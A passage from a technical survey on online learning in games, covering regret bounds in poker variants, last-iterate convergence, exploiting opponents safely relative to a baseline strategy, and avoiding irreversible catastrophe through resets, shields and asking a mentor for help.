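Fiegel and colleagues' bound for Balanced FTRL includes its constants, so a learner can calculate it before the first playthrough. Let *N* be the learner's total number of actions, which is *XA* if every information set has the same number. With probability at least 1 − δ, the regret of the version based on Shannon entropy is at most

(√(2 ln *N*) + 3√(2 ln(3*N*/δ))) × √(*HNT*)

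Dividing by *T* gives the largest average shortfall per playthrough. With rewards between 0 and 1, a bound above 1 says nothing, because no learner can miss more than 1 point. At 95% confidence, the bound gives the following for the first player in three small games:

| Game | Most decisions per playthrough | Actions | Playthroughs before the bound falls below 1 | Playthroughs for a shortfall of 0.05 |
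|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kuhn poker | 2 | 12 | 4,100 | 1.7 million |
| Leduc poker | 4 | 1,092 | 1.4 million | 560 million |
| Liar's dice, one die each | 7 | 24,570 | 72 million | 29 billion |

A computer can play Kuhn poker 1.7 million times quickly. But in a war game with a trillion actions and ten decisions, the bound would stay above 1 for about 10¹⁶ playthroughs, which would take three centuries at a million playthroughs a second. Until then, the bound would be true but wouldn't help anyone decide whether to play. It counts every action in the game, including those no sensible player would consider, whereas a certificate depends only on the part explored so far.

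Fiegel and colleagues found that the algorithms performed barely better than their bounds in these three games with the settings that the theory recommends. When the researchers tuned the learning speed separately for each algorithm and game, the algorithms did much better than their bounds. They all performed about equally well despite their very different guarantees, with Adaptive FTRL slightly behind. However, tuning requires playing the same game many times with different settings, which a learner can do in a simulator but not in its first live match.

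### Safe on average, exploitable today

The figures in the first table's last column apply to each player's average strategy over all playthroughs. A player's final strategy may be much worse. Suppose that in the running 2×2 game the learner plays row 1 with certainty in 40 rounds and row 2 with certainty in another 60. Its average strategy is the ideal 0.4 mix, which has an exploitability of 0, but the strategy it used in each round had an exploitability of 1.2.

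Low-regret algorithms that play each other often cycle around an equilibrium without settling on it. A hostile opponent could not exploit this forever, because the regret bound limits the learner's total losses as long as it keeps learning. But the bound no longer applies if a developer stops the training and deploys the latest strategy.

The developer could deploy the average strategy instead. In a game tree, the average at each information set has to give more weight to strategies that were more likely to reach it. If one strategy reaches an information set with probability 0.9 and always bets there, and another reaches it with probability 0.1 and never bets, their average bets there 90% of the time. The average is easy to compute when the strategies are tables of probabilities, but there is no clear way to compute it when they are neural networks.

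Even the learner's average strategy is safe only if both players were learning. If the opponent never bets in Kuhn poker, for example, the learner can have low regret without learning how to respond to a bet. Both its average and current strategies may then be highly exploitable by an opponent who does bet.

### Why it takes longer to make the current strategy safe

In *The Harder Path*, Fiegel, Menard and colleagues (2025) study how quickly two players' current strategies can approach equilibrium in matrix games with noisy rewards when neither player sees the other's actions. They find that playing well slows learning.

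When the column player in the running game uses its equilibrium mix, both rows earn 0.2 on average, so the learner can't tell from its average rewards which mix of rows is safe. In general, suppose the learner has to distinguish two versions of a game that differ by ε in some payoffs and require different mixes. If the opponent's mix is δ away from equilibrium, the learner's average rewards in the two versions differ by only about δ × ε. When the opponent is free to play badly, δ can be large, and the learner can detect the difference in about 1/ε² rounds. But if the opponent also has to stay within ε of equilibrium, the difference is about ε², and detecting it takes about 1/ε⁴ rounds. For ε = 0.01, this is 100 million rounds instead of 10,000.

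The current strategies can therefore approach equilibrium no faster than *t*^(−1/4) if the guarantee must hold with high probability. If only the expected gap matters, the limit is *t*^(−1/3), because the players can then occasionally use bad strategies to gather information. Ignoring constants, after a million rounds these rates give gaps of about 0.03 and 0.01, compared with 0.001 for the average strategies.

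Fiegel and colleagues reach the *t*^(−1/3) rate for the expected gap with a simple method in which the players explore together in some rounds and use their best strategies so far in the others. By the millionth round, they explore about 1% of the time. To explore in the same rounds, the two players have to agree on a shared random number beforehand, which is possible in a simulator but not against an enemy. Fiegel and colleagues left open whether any method could reach *t*^(−1/4) with high probability.

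*Optimal last-iterate convergence in matrix games with bandit feedback using the log-barrier* (Fiegel, Ménard and colleagues, 2026) removes the need for a shared number. Its method penalises strategies for having probabilities close to zero, and gradually weakens this penalty. With high probability, the gap between the current strategies and equilibrium shrinks as *t*^(−1/4), up to a logarithmic factor, throughout training. The same result holds for games with hidden information and several moves.

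The bound holds only if both players run the algorithm. Each update changes the whole tree, which is slow in a large game. The bound's constant is also very large. For Kuhn poker, which has 24 actions between the two players, the bound at 95% confidence stays above the largest possible gap for several trillion playthroughs. Fiegel and colleagues expect the constants to be reasonable in practice but have not proved it.

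### What changes when the opponent's actions are visible

*Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence for Zero-Sum Games with Bandit Feedback and Opponent Actions* (Hait, Li and colleagues, May 2026) proves that players' current strategies in matrix games can converge at the faster *t*^(−1/2) rate if each player sees the other's actions. The players can then estimate every cell of the matrix separately, even while both are close to equilibrium.

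They still can't simply stop playing actions that look bad. Hait and colleagues give an example that, in rewards for the row player, looks like this:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Row 1** | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| **Row 2** | −1 | 0 | ε |
| **Row 3** | 0 | −ε | 0 |

The value of this game is 0, and row 3 has an exploitability of ε, which is small and unknown to the players at first. They can learn ε only if one of them plays row 2 against column 3 or column 2 against row 3. But row 2 loses a point against column 1, and column 2 loses a point against row 1. If the players drop row 2 and column 2 early because these actions look bad, they can never learn ε.

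Hait and colleagues' algorithm therefore keeps a small probability on every action and reduces it as the estimates improve. It holds each strategy fixed for a stretch of rounds, then solves the estimated matrix again with a weaker penalty on small probabilities. The number of strategy changes grows only as log *t*. In experiments on security games, the algorithm approached equilibrium faster than methods that ignore the opponent's actions.

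*Fast Last-Iterate Convergence in Zero-Sum Markov Games with Bandit Feedback* (2026) studies the same question for games that move between states. This line of work is harder to apply to poker, because an opponent's action in a matrix game corresponds in poker to a complete plan for every card the opponent might hold and every bet it might face. In one hand, a player sees the opponent's bets and sometimes its cards, but never the whole plan, so Hait and colleagues' faster rate does not carry over directly.

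## Exploring without losing much compared with a trusted strategy

A learner that begins with no strategy may need millions of playthroughs before its guarantees rule anything out. In practice, many learners begin with something. A firm already has a pricing policy, and the developers of a poker program may have computed a sound strategy before its first live game. A learner with a baseline strategy like this can fall back on it at any time, and can measure its own losses against it:

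baseline regret = (expected total the baseline would have earned against the same opponent moves) − (the learner's expected total)

A learner that always plays the baseline loses nothing compared with it, but may earn nothing extra from a weak opponent. Exp3 can exploit such an opponent, but in the running 2×2 game its guarantee only limits its shortfall from the game's value to 929 points over 10,000 rounds. Ideally, a learner would lose only a small fixed amount compared with the baseline, however long the game lasted, and still collect most of what a weak opponent gives away.

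### A baseline with only one action

*The Pareto Regret Frontier for Bandits* (Lattimore, 2015) proves that this is impossible under bandit feedback if the baseline always plays the same action. One motivating example is a company that tries new strategies but wants especially small regret if its existing strategy turns out to be nearly the best.

Suppose the baseline always plays row 1, and the learner may fall at most *B* points behind it over *T* rounds. Row 2 is either better or worse than row 1 by ε points a round, and the rewards are noisy. The learner needs about 1/ε² plays of row 2 to find out which. If row 2 is worse, each play loses ε points, so the test loses about 1/ε points in total. The learner can therefore run the test only if 1/ε is at most *B*. If row 2 is better by slightly less than 1/*B*, the learner never finds out, and it misses nearly *T*/*B* points.

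| Permitted loss compared with row 1 | Possible regret compared with row 2 over 10,000 rounds |
|---|---|
| 100 | 100 |
| 10 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 10,000 |

These figures ignore constants. In the last row, the learner may miss everything that row 2 offered. With *K* actions, the regret compared with at least one of the other actions is of order *TK*/*B*. Lattimore also gives a method that matches this limit up to a constant when the reward probabilities stay fixed, so nobody can prove a much stronger limit for that case.

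The limit disappears if the learner sees what every action would have earned, because it can then evaluate row 2 without playing it. A little random play does not remove the limit. A learner that plays row 2 in 1% of rounds loses 100 points over 10,000 rounds if row 2 earns one point less per round.

If the baseline already mixes its actions, a learner can explore by following it. For example, if the baseline plays row 2 a tenth of the time, the learner sees about 1,000 rewards from row 2 in 10,000 rounds. It loses nothing compared with the baseline, because the baseline would have made those plays too.

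### Doubling the explorer's weight

Müller, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Best of Both Worlds*, turn this observation into an algorithm. They adapt phased aggression, a method that earlier researchers designed for learners who see every action's reward. The learner combines the baseline with an explorer, a low-regret algorithm much like Exp3. With *A* actions and rewards rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, it works as follows:

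1. Let δ be the smallest probability that the baseline gives to any action, and set *R* = √(2*T* ln *A*)/δ. Give the explorer a weight of α = 1/*R* and start it with equal probabilities for all actions.
2. In each round, use the explorer's strategy with probability α and the baseline otherwise.
3. Update the explorer with importance-weighted estimates of the missed reward, using the overall probability of the action played.
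4. Add up the estimates since the current phase began. If some single action seems to have earned over 2*R* points more than the baseline, start a new phase. Double α, up to a maximum of 1, and reset the explorer to equal probabilities.

Once α reaches 1, the learner stops using the baseline and follows only the explorer. The learner needs to know the range of possible rewards and the number of rounds, but doesn't need to know the payoff matrix or the opponent's actions.

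The learner can double the explorer's weight because earlier gains cover each increase in the possible loss. Within a phase, the explorer can fall at most about *R* points behind the baseline. Its weight in the first phase is 1/*R*, so the learner as a whole falls at most 1 point behind. The weight doubles with each new phase, so this limit rises to 2 points, then 4, then 8. A new phase begins only after some action has beaten the baseline by more than 2*R*. The explorer is at most *R* points behind that action, so it has beaten the baseline by at least *R*. The learner has therefore gained at least as many points in that phase as it put at risk.

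| Phase | Most the learner can lose in this phase | Least it has gained in earlier phases | Furthest it can be behind overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| 4 | 8 | 7 | 1 |

This reasoning works only if the estimates are not too large, and δ limits their size. While the explorer's weight is small, the learner plays every action with probability nearly δ or more, so no estimate is much larger than 1/δ. If the baseline almost never played some action, an estimate would occasionally be enormous, and the explorer could no longer stay within *R* of the best action.

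Müller and colleagues prove that the baseline regret is at most 1 against any opponent, and that the regret compared with the best single action is of order √*T*/δ, apart from logarithms. Payoffs in the running game span 3 points, so a baseline regret of 1 on the rescaled range equals 3 points in the original game. A learner with the 0.4 mix as its baseline can therefore expect at least 2,000 − 3 = 1,997 points over 10,000 rounds, compared with the 1,071 that Exp3's bound guarantees.

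They also show that some dependence on δ is unavoidable. For some baselines, any method with constant regret compared with the baseline can have regret of order √(*T*/δ) compared with the best action. If δ is 0.01, this is 10√*T*, while the bound for their own method is 100√*T*, so there may be room for improvement.

If the equilibrium strategy never uses some actions, the learner can leave them out and run the method on the rest. It is still protected from losing much compared with the equilibrium strategy, but it competes only with the best strategy limited to the remaining actions. If the baseline always plays the same row, the learner has nothing left to explore, as Lattimore's result requires.

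### Ten thousand rounds of rock-paper-scissors

In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium strategy plays each action a third of the time, so δ is 1/3. A win counts as 1, a draw as 0.5 and a loss as 0. For 10,000 rounds, *R* is 3 × √(20,000 × ln 3), or about 445. The explorer starts with a weight of about 0.002, so the learner uses it in roughly 22 of the 10,000 rounds. The weight would reach its maximum after nine doublings, so there are at most ten phases.

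Suppose the opponent always plays scissors. Rock earns 1 point a round and the baseline earns 0.5, so the estimated advantage of rock grows by half a point a round. This estimate has to pass 2*R*, or about 889 points, before the explorer's weight doubles, which takes about 1,780 rounds. By the end of the match, the learner is only in its sixth phase and the explorer's weight is 0.07. The learner finishes about 50 points ahead of the baseline, although always playing rock would have put it 5,000 points ahead.

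In a run of a million rounds, the method does much better against the same opponent. Each phase takes about 17,800 rounds, so the learner relies entirely on the explorer after about 231,000 rounds. It finishes roughly 390,000 points ahead of the baseline, out of a possible 500,000. Although its losses are limited from the first round, the learner may have to wait a long time to gain from a weak opponent.

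The one-point limit also applies only to the expected total. Even if a player always follows the equilibrium strategy, luck makes its total vary, with a standard deviation of about 41 points over 10,000 rounds. A learner that finishes 60 points down may only have been unlucky, and its owner could not tell from one match whether exploration had lost it any points.

### The same method in poker

Müller and colleagues extend the method to games with hidden information and several moves. The baseline regret is again at most 1, and the overall regret is of order √(*XH*³*T*)/δ, where *X* is the number of the learner's information sets and *H* the number of moves. The explorer uses importance-weighted estimates for whole sequences of moves and, in the last phase, the balanced updates of Bai and colleagues.

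But δ is now the smallest probability, over all sequences of the learner's own moves, that the baseline would make every choice in the sequence. In a game with ten two-way decisions, δ is at most 1/1,024. The bound on overall regret then falls to one point per playthrough only after about a trillion playthroughs, ignoring constants and logarithms. The protection against loss does not weaken in this way, so a learner in a long game may be safe but almost never exploit anyone.

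The experiments used Kuhn poker, with the players' roles made symmetric so that the game's value is 0. The equilibrium strategy never uses some actions, so the learner left them out too, which made δ equal to 1/3. In matches of 1,000 hands, neither the equilibrium strategy nor the new method lost money, and both won a significant amount from an ordinary low-regret algorithm.

The experiments also included three flawed opponents. One followed the equilibrium strategy but always bet with a jack, and the equilibrium strategy won nothing from it. A second opponent bet or called with a king or queen but never with a jack. Against both, the new method at first earned about as much as the equilibrium strategy, then exploited the opponent nearly as well as possible. The ordinary low-regret algorithm eventually won at the same rate but lost money at the start. The third opponent played at random in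 a fifth of its hands, and the new method did slightly better against it than the equilibrium strategy.

The experiments evidently used bolder settings than the theorem's, which is probably why these results are more encouraging than the theory. For 1,000 hands of Kuhn poker, the theorem's formula sets the threshold for ending the first phase above 3,000 points. Nobody can win more than two chips in a hand, so no opponent could have reached that threshold. The proof that the loss stays below 1 does not necessarily cover the bolder settings.

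### When every action's reward is visible

With more information, a learner can avoid losing much even compared with a baseline that always plays one action. *Learning Safely Without Knowing the World* (Hu, Cai and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) presents COMPASS-Hedge, which is for a learner that sees, after each round, what every action would have earned. One of the paper's examples is an investor who does not want to fall behind a benchmark index. The returns of all the assets are public, including the returns of assets the investor did not buy.

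COMPASS-Hedge also shifts weight from the baseline to an explorer in phases. Müller and colleagues' method fixes *R* in advance, which requires knowing the number of rounds. COMPASS-Hedge instead starts with a small estimate of the explorer's regret and doubles the estimate whenever the observed regret exceeds it, so the user doesn't have to supply the number of rounds or any other settings.

Its baseline regret is of order log² *T*, which is about 85 after 10,000 rounds if the constant is 1. This limit is looser than 1 point, but in exchange the method's overall regret is close to √*T* against an arbitrary sequence of rewards. If each action's rewards come from a fixed distribution and the best action leads by Δ a round, the regret is only of order log *A* × log² *T*/Δ. The method achieves both bounds without being told which situation applies.

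Two conditions limit its use in unknown games. First, the learner must be able to work out what the other rows would have earned, which requires the payoff matrix as well as the opponent's column. Second, the proof restricts how much the opponent may react to past events. Over any stretch of rounds, the total effect of those events on the expected rewards must stay within a constant times the square root of the stretch's length. One small investor may have little effect on a stock market, but an enemy in a war game would react to every move.

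### Spending an opponent's gifts

If the learner knows the whole game, it can avoid even a constant expected loss. *Safe Opponent Exploitation* (Ganzfried and Sandholm, 2015) shows how to exploit an opponent while earning at least the game's value in expectation. Ganzfried and Sandholm had earlier conjectured that this was impossible (Jeary and Turrini, 2023, *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies*).

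The learner risks only what the opponent has already given away. An opponent makes a gift by choosing a strategy that is not a best reply to one of the learner's equilibrium strategies. The learner keeps a budget of these gifts. In each round, it works out the best reply to its current model of the opponent. If that reply's exploitability is no more than the budget, the learner plays it, and otherwise it plays an equilibrium strategy. After the round, it adds its expected reward minus the game's value to the budget, so the budget shrinks if the expected reward was below the value.

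Suppose the running game has a third column that pays the learner 1 in both rows. The value is still 0.2, because a sensible opponent never plays this column. If the opponent plays it twice while the learner uses the 0.4 mix, the learner earns 0.8 above the value each time and has a budget of 1.6. Always playing row 1 has an exploitability of 1.2, so the learner's budget allows it to try this once. If the opponent answers with column 2, the learner earns −1 and its budget falls to 0.4. It then has to go back to the 0.4 mix, but it has earned 1 point over the three rounds, which is more than the 0.6 it would have earned by getting the game's value each round.

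In poker, the learner never sees the opponent's full strategy. It therefore assumes that the opponent used the strategy most damaging to the learner among those consistent with the moves and cards it saw, so that it does not mistake luck for a gift from the opponent.

There are no gifts in the original game with two columns or in rock-paper-scissors. The equilibrium strategy earns exactly the game's value whatever the opponent does, so the budget stays at 0 and the learner can never leave equilibrium, even against someone who always plays scissors. Müller and colleagues' method can profit from that opponent because it accepts an expected loss of up to one point. It also has a bound on how much profit the learner misses, and Müller and colleagues note that the gift-based methods lack one.

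### Starting from an imperfect strategy

Gift budgets require an exact equilibrium strategy, which nobody can compute for the largest games. Two-player no-limit Texas hold'em has about 10¹⁶¹ decision points, so programs solve a simplified version and translate the resulting strategy back to the full game. Jeary and Turrini therefore measure gifts relative to the worst-case reward of whatever strategy the learner starts with.

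In the running game, an even mix of the rows has a worst case of 0. If the opponent plays column 1, the mix earns 0.5, which the learner counts as a gift. The learner can then take risks that a learner with the 0.4 mix could not. An opponent can exploit this by playing column 1 for a while and column 2 whenever the learner switches to row 1. The learner's expected average still can't fall below 0, but it can fall below the game's value of 0.2. *Safe and Robust Subgame Exploitation in Imperfect Information Games* (2024) similarly requires only that adapting to an opponent should not make a strategy more exploitable.

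Li and Huang (2026), in *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits*, check each new strategy directly before using it. Their agent plays poker from a known game tree and starts with a near-exact equilibrium strategy. It then repeats the following steps:

1. Count how often the opponent takes each action in similar situations, such as facing a bet with a weak hand.
2. Treat a habit as real only when a confidence sequence places its frequency more than 0.10 away from the equilibrium frequency. Assume the smallest deviation that fits the data.
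3. Compute a strategy against an opponent who has these habits part of the time and otherwise plays freely.
4. Work out the most that any opponent could win against this complete strategy, using the whole game tree. Play the strategy only if its exploitability is within a limit chosen in advance.

If the model of the opponent is wrong, the agent may miss out on profit, but its losses can't exceed the limit, because the check in step 4 doesn't use the model.

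In Leduc poker, with its exploitability limited to 0.15 chips a hand, the agent played 800 hands against each of 24 flawed opponents. By the end it was winning 0.209 chips a hand more than the equilibrium strategy. An agent that waited for firm proof of profit before switching fully to a best reply gained 0.034, and an agent with perfect knowledge of the opponents would have gained 1.169. Another agent used the same model but played the best reply to it half the time. It gained slightly more, 0.227, but its exploitability reached 2.04, over 13 times the limit.

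Li and Huang then audited 12,000 hands of Leduc against three opponents that changed their play to trap the agent. The expected loss never exceeded the computed bound by more than a small tolerance for numerical error. Against an opponent that always played the best reply, the worst hand had an expected loss of 0.0633 chips, exactly the computed bound. Without the limit, the agent lost an average of 1.79 chips a hand to the same opponent. Audits of two other games brought the total to 36,000 hands, with no violations. Since the bound follows from a short proof, the audit is mainly evidence that the program implements it correctly.

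The limit applies to each hand, so the permitted loss grows with the length of the match. At 0.15 chips a hand, it reaches 120 chips after 800 hands, whereas Müller and colleagues' limit stays at 1 point. Li and Huang's agent also needs a lot of evidence before it departs from equilibrium. Confirming that an opponent takes some action 28% of the time instead of 10% requires around 1,000 observations of that situation, and 800 hands provide only tens of observations. Among 12 opponents whose flaws were spread thinly over many decisions, the agent departed from equilibrium against one after 800 hands and against seven after 5,000.

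| Method | What it requires | Largest expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Müller and colleagues | The learner's own rewards, and a baseline that mixes all the actions in use | 1 point in total, compared with the baseline |
| Hu and colleagues | The reward of every action after each round | Order log² *T* in total, compared with the baseline |
| Ganzfried and Sandholm | The whole game and an exact equilibrium strategy | None, compared with the game's value |
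| Jeary and Turrini | The whole game and any starting strategy | None, compared with that strategy's worst case |
| Li and Huang | The whole game and a near-exact equilibrium strategy | A chosen limit per hand, compared with the game's value |

### Where the baseline comes from

The last three methods in the table compute worst cases from the full rules, so they can't start in an unknown game. Müller and colleagues' method can. Its most attractive guarantee is that a learner in a symmetric game loses at most a constant amount, but this assumes that the baseline is a minimax strategy. A learner may know from symmetry that the game's value is 0 without knowing which strategy secures it. Finding that strategy is the problem the learner set out to solve, so the baseline has to come from somewhere else.

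A mistaken baseline can be worse than none. Suppose someone tells the learner that an even mix is safe in the running game, and the opponent always plays column 2. The even mix then earns 0 a round. The learner will eventually find that row 2 does better, but with the settings for 10,000 rounds, it takes about 1,400 rounds to double the explorer's weight for the first time. By the end it has collected about 420 points. Earning the game's value every round would have given it 2,000, and Exp3, which has no baseline, is guaranteed at least 1,071. Given enough rounds, the √*T*/δ bound guarantees that the learner overcomes the mistake, because at least one row always earns at least the game's value.

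A developer might take the baseline from a simulator, where Zhang and Sandholm's certificates can bound its exploitability. The bound applies to the real game only if the simulator matches it. A long winning record is weaker evidence that a baseline is hard to exploit. KataGo had such a record, but attackers trained specifically against it still beat it. Many trusted strategies, such as a standard price or an established battle drill, always choose the same action in the same situation. With a baseline like this, Lattimore's limit rules out exploring without losing much compared with it.

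The guarantee is easier to justify for an organisation that would otherwise have carried on as before. A firm can want to do no worse than its current pricing policy without believing that the policy is a minimax strategy. But baseline regret compares the learner with the old policy against the same opponent moves, and those moves may depend on what the learner does. Suppose a rival keeps its prices fixed until it notices the firm experimenting, then cuts them permanently. The old policy would also have earned little against the lower prices, so the firm's baseline regret stays small, even though the firm would have earned much more if it had never experimented.

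## Irreversible moves and limits on harm

If a firm's experiment provokes a permanent price cut, the firm can't restore the old market by learning from its mistake. Most of the guarantees described so far tolerate early losses because later gains will outweigh them. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, point out that such guarantees assume no single mistake does too much damage. They instead study a learner whose payoff in each round is its chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round. Its chance of surviving the whole run is the product of these payoffs, not their sum.

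A learner with a 99.9% chance of surviving each round has a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 rounds and about a one in 22,000 chance of surviving 10,000. Long runs may not be safe even if the average risk per round shrinks to zero. If the risk per round is 1/√*T* in a run of *T* rounds, the average tends to zero as runs get longer, but the risks add up to √*T*, so catastrophe becomes almost certain. Plaut and colleagues therefore require the total risk over the run to tend to zero.

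The choice of benchmark can also hide a disaster. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) notes that some measures compare the learner only with the best it could still do from its current position. Once a learner has wrecked its only vehicle, it gets a perfect score on these measures because no other choice would earn more.

### Two worlds that look the same

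Suppose a learner can choose between a familiar action, which gives a reward of 0.5 per round and changes nothing, and an untried action, which it can never undo. Depending on which of two possible worlds the learner is in, the untried action leads to a state that gives a reward of 1 in every later round or to one that gives 0 in every later round. Plaut and colleagues call this kind of problem "Heaven or Hell".

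No learner can do well in both worlds. Suppose it first takes the untried action in round *k* of a run of *T* rounds:

- If the action leads to Heaven, the learner has missed half a point in each of the *k* − 1 rounds before it.
- If the action leads to Hell, the learner misses half a point in round *k* and in every later round.

The two losses add up to *T*/2 for every *k*, and also if the learner never takes the action. The learner sees the same things in both worlds until round *k*, so it must choose *k* the same way in both, even if it chooses at random. Its expected loss is therefore at least *T*/4 in one of them. Over 10,000 rounds that is 2,500 points, and a longer run doesn't reduce the average of 0.25 a round.

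With two ordinary slot machines, the learner would try the new machine a few times and go back if it was worse. Here it can't go back after even one trial. An optimistic method like R-max takes the untried action almost immediately. Its guarantee still holds in Hell, but only because the guarantee is measured against the value from the worst starting state, which is 0.

### A familiar action can become a trap

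Without an opponent, the learner could at least repeat the action it knew, but an adversary can make even that unsafe. Suppose the familiar action has earned 0.5 in each of 1,000 rounds, always against the same reply. The opponent also has a second reply that it has never used, and that reply sends the learner to Hell. The learner's records would be the same if the second reply were harmless, so the learner can't use them to tell whether repeating the action is safe.

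In a repeated matrix game, a column the opponent has withheld can harm the learner only one round at a time. In a game with traps, the loss depends on how many rounds are left. If the opponent springs the trap with 9,000 rounds left, the learner loses 4,500 points and can no longer use what it has learned.

An opponent's memory can create a trap even in a game with only one state. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, define policy regret, which compares the learner's earnings with what another strategy would have earned if the opponent had reacted to that strategy instead. Policy regret therefore includes the loss when the learner's move provokes a rival into a permanent price cut, which baseline regret misses. They prove that, against an adaptive opponent with unlimited memory, no bandit algorithm can guarantee policy regret that grows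 more slowly than the number of rounds.

If the opponent's memory is limited, a general technique converts any bandit algorithm with sublinear regret into one with sublinear policy regret. For example, a rival that looks back only ten weeks will forget a firm's pricing experiment after that time. The firm can keep each price for much longer than ten weeks, so that most of the results reflect how the rival responds to that price alone.

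### Five ways to restore a guarantee

Kuminov and Tennenholtz gave their learner a reset action so it could escape such traps. Plaut and colleagues' 2025 paper sorts the remedies into three groups: making every error recoverable, giving the learner prior knowledge, and letting it ask for help. Prior knowledge can take several forms, so the table lists five remedies.

| What the learner has | How it treats the untried action |
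|---|---|
| A reset | Tries it, and leaves Hell at the next reset |
| Beliefs about the ways back | Tries it only if it is likely enough to be able to return |
| A safe starting area and smoothly varying outcomes | Tries it only after similar actions have turned out well |
| A model of the dangers | Never tries it if the model says it might lead to Hell |
| A helper | Asks first |

### Resets and ways back

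If the learner can reset every 20 steps, it loses at most 10 points by entering Hell instead of taking the familiar action, plus the penalty for resetting. Methods that learn from repeated playthroughs also rely on resets. A simulator can easily provide them, but a firm that goes bankrupt can't return the market to an earlier state and try again.

A learner without a reset might still be able to find its own way back. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, observe that most exploration methods assume ergodicity, which means that the learner can reach any state from any other and so can eventually recover from any mistake. A helicopter that has crashed cannot recover. Their learner therefore explores only in ways that are δ-safe. If someone recalled it at a random moment, it could return to its home state with probability at least δ, given its beliefs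 about how the world works.

They reject three simpler definitions of safety:

- A list of safe states and actions is not enough, because safety also depends on how often the learner uses them. If a bridge collapses in 1% of crossings, one crossing is 99% safe, but the chance of surviving 100 crossings is only 37%.
- It is not enough for every possible world to contain a way back. If the route home is on the left in one world and on the right in the other, and the wrong turn is fatal, the learner needs one plan that works without knowing which world it is in.
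- Averaging the possible worlds is not enough either. Suppose a gate is either always open or always locked, with equal probability. In the average world it opens half the time, so a learner that tries ten times seems to have a 99.9% chance of getting through. Its real chance is 50%.

Deciding whether any δ-safe way of exploring exists is NP-hard, so Moldovan and Abbeel use the average world and subtract a penalty for each uncertain move. This gives a lower bound on the true chance of returning. For the gate, the average chance of passing on the first try is 0.5 and the penalty is also 0.5, so the bound is 0 and the learner does not count the gate as a way back. This is safe but overcautious, since the true chance is 50%.

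The learner first computes the best way home from every state, then looks for the most informative exploration that keeps the bound above δ. It repeats both computations after every step and could handle grids of up to 50 by 100 squares. The guarantee depends on the accuracy of the learner's initial beliefs, and it accounts for chance but not for an opponent's deliberate moves. In a war game, an opponent might leave the road home open until the learner had gone too far to return by any other route, then block it.

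### Spreading out from a safe start

A learner that knows a safe starting area can sometimes judge whether an action is safe from the results of similar ones. For example, if its safety margin is 0.3 at its current position and changes by at most 0.1 per metre, everywhere within three metres must be safe. After measuring the margin at the edge of this area, the learner may be able to move further.

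*Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) applies this idea to a rover on Martian terrain. A Gaussian process is a statistical model that uses nearby measurements to predict values at unvisited points, each with a margin of error. The rover moves to a place only if the model classifies it as safe with enough confidence and the rover can get back to the area already known to be safe.

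The test area measured 120 by 70 metres and included a crater and a hill. The rover explored over 80% of the ground it could safely reach. A version that did not check whether it could get back soon got stuck with no safe path to its next target, and random exploration eventually attempted an unsafe action. Another method stayed safe but covered only a small part of the area in the same number of steps.

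The crater did not change while the rover explored, but measurements of this kind are much less useful if an opponent can lay a mine on ground that was safe yesterday. They also fail at sudden drops, like the ridge in the earlier missile example.

### Blocking moves that might be fatal

A learner may know what could destroy it without knowing how to earn high rewards. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) uses this knowledge to build a shield, a program that blocks dangerous actions and lets any learning algorithm choose among the rest. The designer writes a safety rule and a simplified model of the environment, then treats the environment as an opponent that can make any move the model allows.

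Suppose a firm goes bankrupt if its cash reserve falls to 0. It knows that keeping its current prices never loses money, except that with only 1 unit left, interest will consume that unit whatever it does. It also knows that a price experiment can lose at most 3 units. A program can build the shield as follows:

1. Mark a reserve of 0 as unsafe.
2. Mark as unsafe every reserve at which each available action could lead to an unsafe one. This adds a reserve of 1.
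3. Repeat step 2 until it adds nothing. At 2 units the firm can keep its prices and stay at 2, so the process ends.
4. Block any action that could lead to an unsafe reserve. The firm may therefore experiment only if it has at least 5 units.

The firm does not need to estimate how profitable the experiments are or how the rival will behave. *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (2022) likewise defines a safe state as one from which some strategy stays safe whatever the environment does. Shields therefore suit games better than the two previous methods do. However, if the rival can really cause a loss of 4, a firm with 5 units may still be ruined. The shield also does not guarantee anything about reward, because a blocked action might have led to Heaven.

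*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) covers models whose transition probabilities are uncertain. The user sets a maximum probability of breaking the safety rule. The shield keeps the learner within that limit against every adversary the uncertain model allows, and always leaves at least one action available. It still needs a finite summary of the states that matter for safety, so someone has to know beforehand what the dangers are.

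### Asking someone who knows

A mentor can warn the learner about a trap that neither the learner's experience nor its model would reveal. In Plaut, Zhu and Russell's setting, the learner can ask a mentor what they would do in the current situation, but it never sees how risky any action was. It tries to survive almost as reliably as the mentor while asking for help in a shrinking share of rounds.

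For this to work, advice about one situation must be useful in similar ones. Plaut and colleagues call this local generalisation: if two situations are a distance *d* apart, using the mentor's action for one in the other increases the risk by at most *L* × *d*, where *L* is a constant. For example, advice about a 3 mm spot on an X-ray should usually apply to a 3.1 mm spot.

Even with this assumption, a learner that asks too rarely is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case. Suppose situations are random points on a line of length 1, divided into 10,000 sections as in Plaut and colleagues' construction. Each section has its own correct action, and advice about one reveals nothing about the others. A learner that asks 1,000 times in a million rounds gets no advice about at least 9,000 sections, and guesses wrong in about half of them. If *L* is 1, each wrong action adds an average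 risk of one in 40,000. The learner makes about 450,000 mistakes, so its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about one in 77,000, even though the mentor is never in danger.

The learner can do much better if the mentor's policy comes from a known class that is simple enough to learn in ordinary online learning. The learner gives each candidate policy a weight, asks the mentor what to do in some randomly chosen rounds, and reduces the weights of policies that disagree with the answer. It also asks whenever it is about to take an action that the mentor has never chosen in a similar enough situation. Learning keeps the number of mistakes small, and asking in unfamiliar situations limits the risk of each one.

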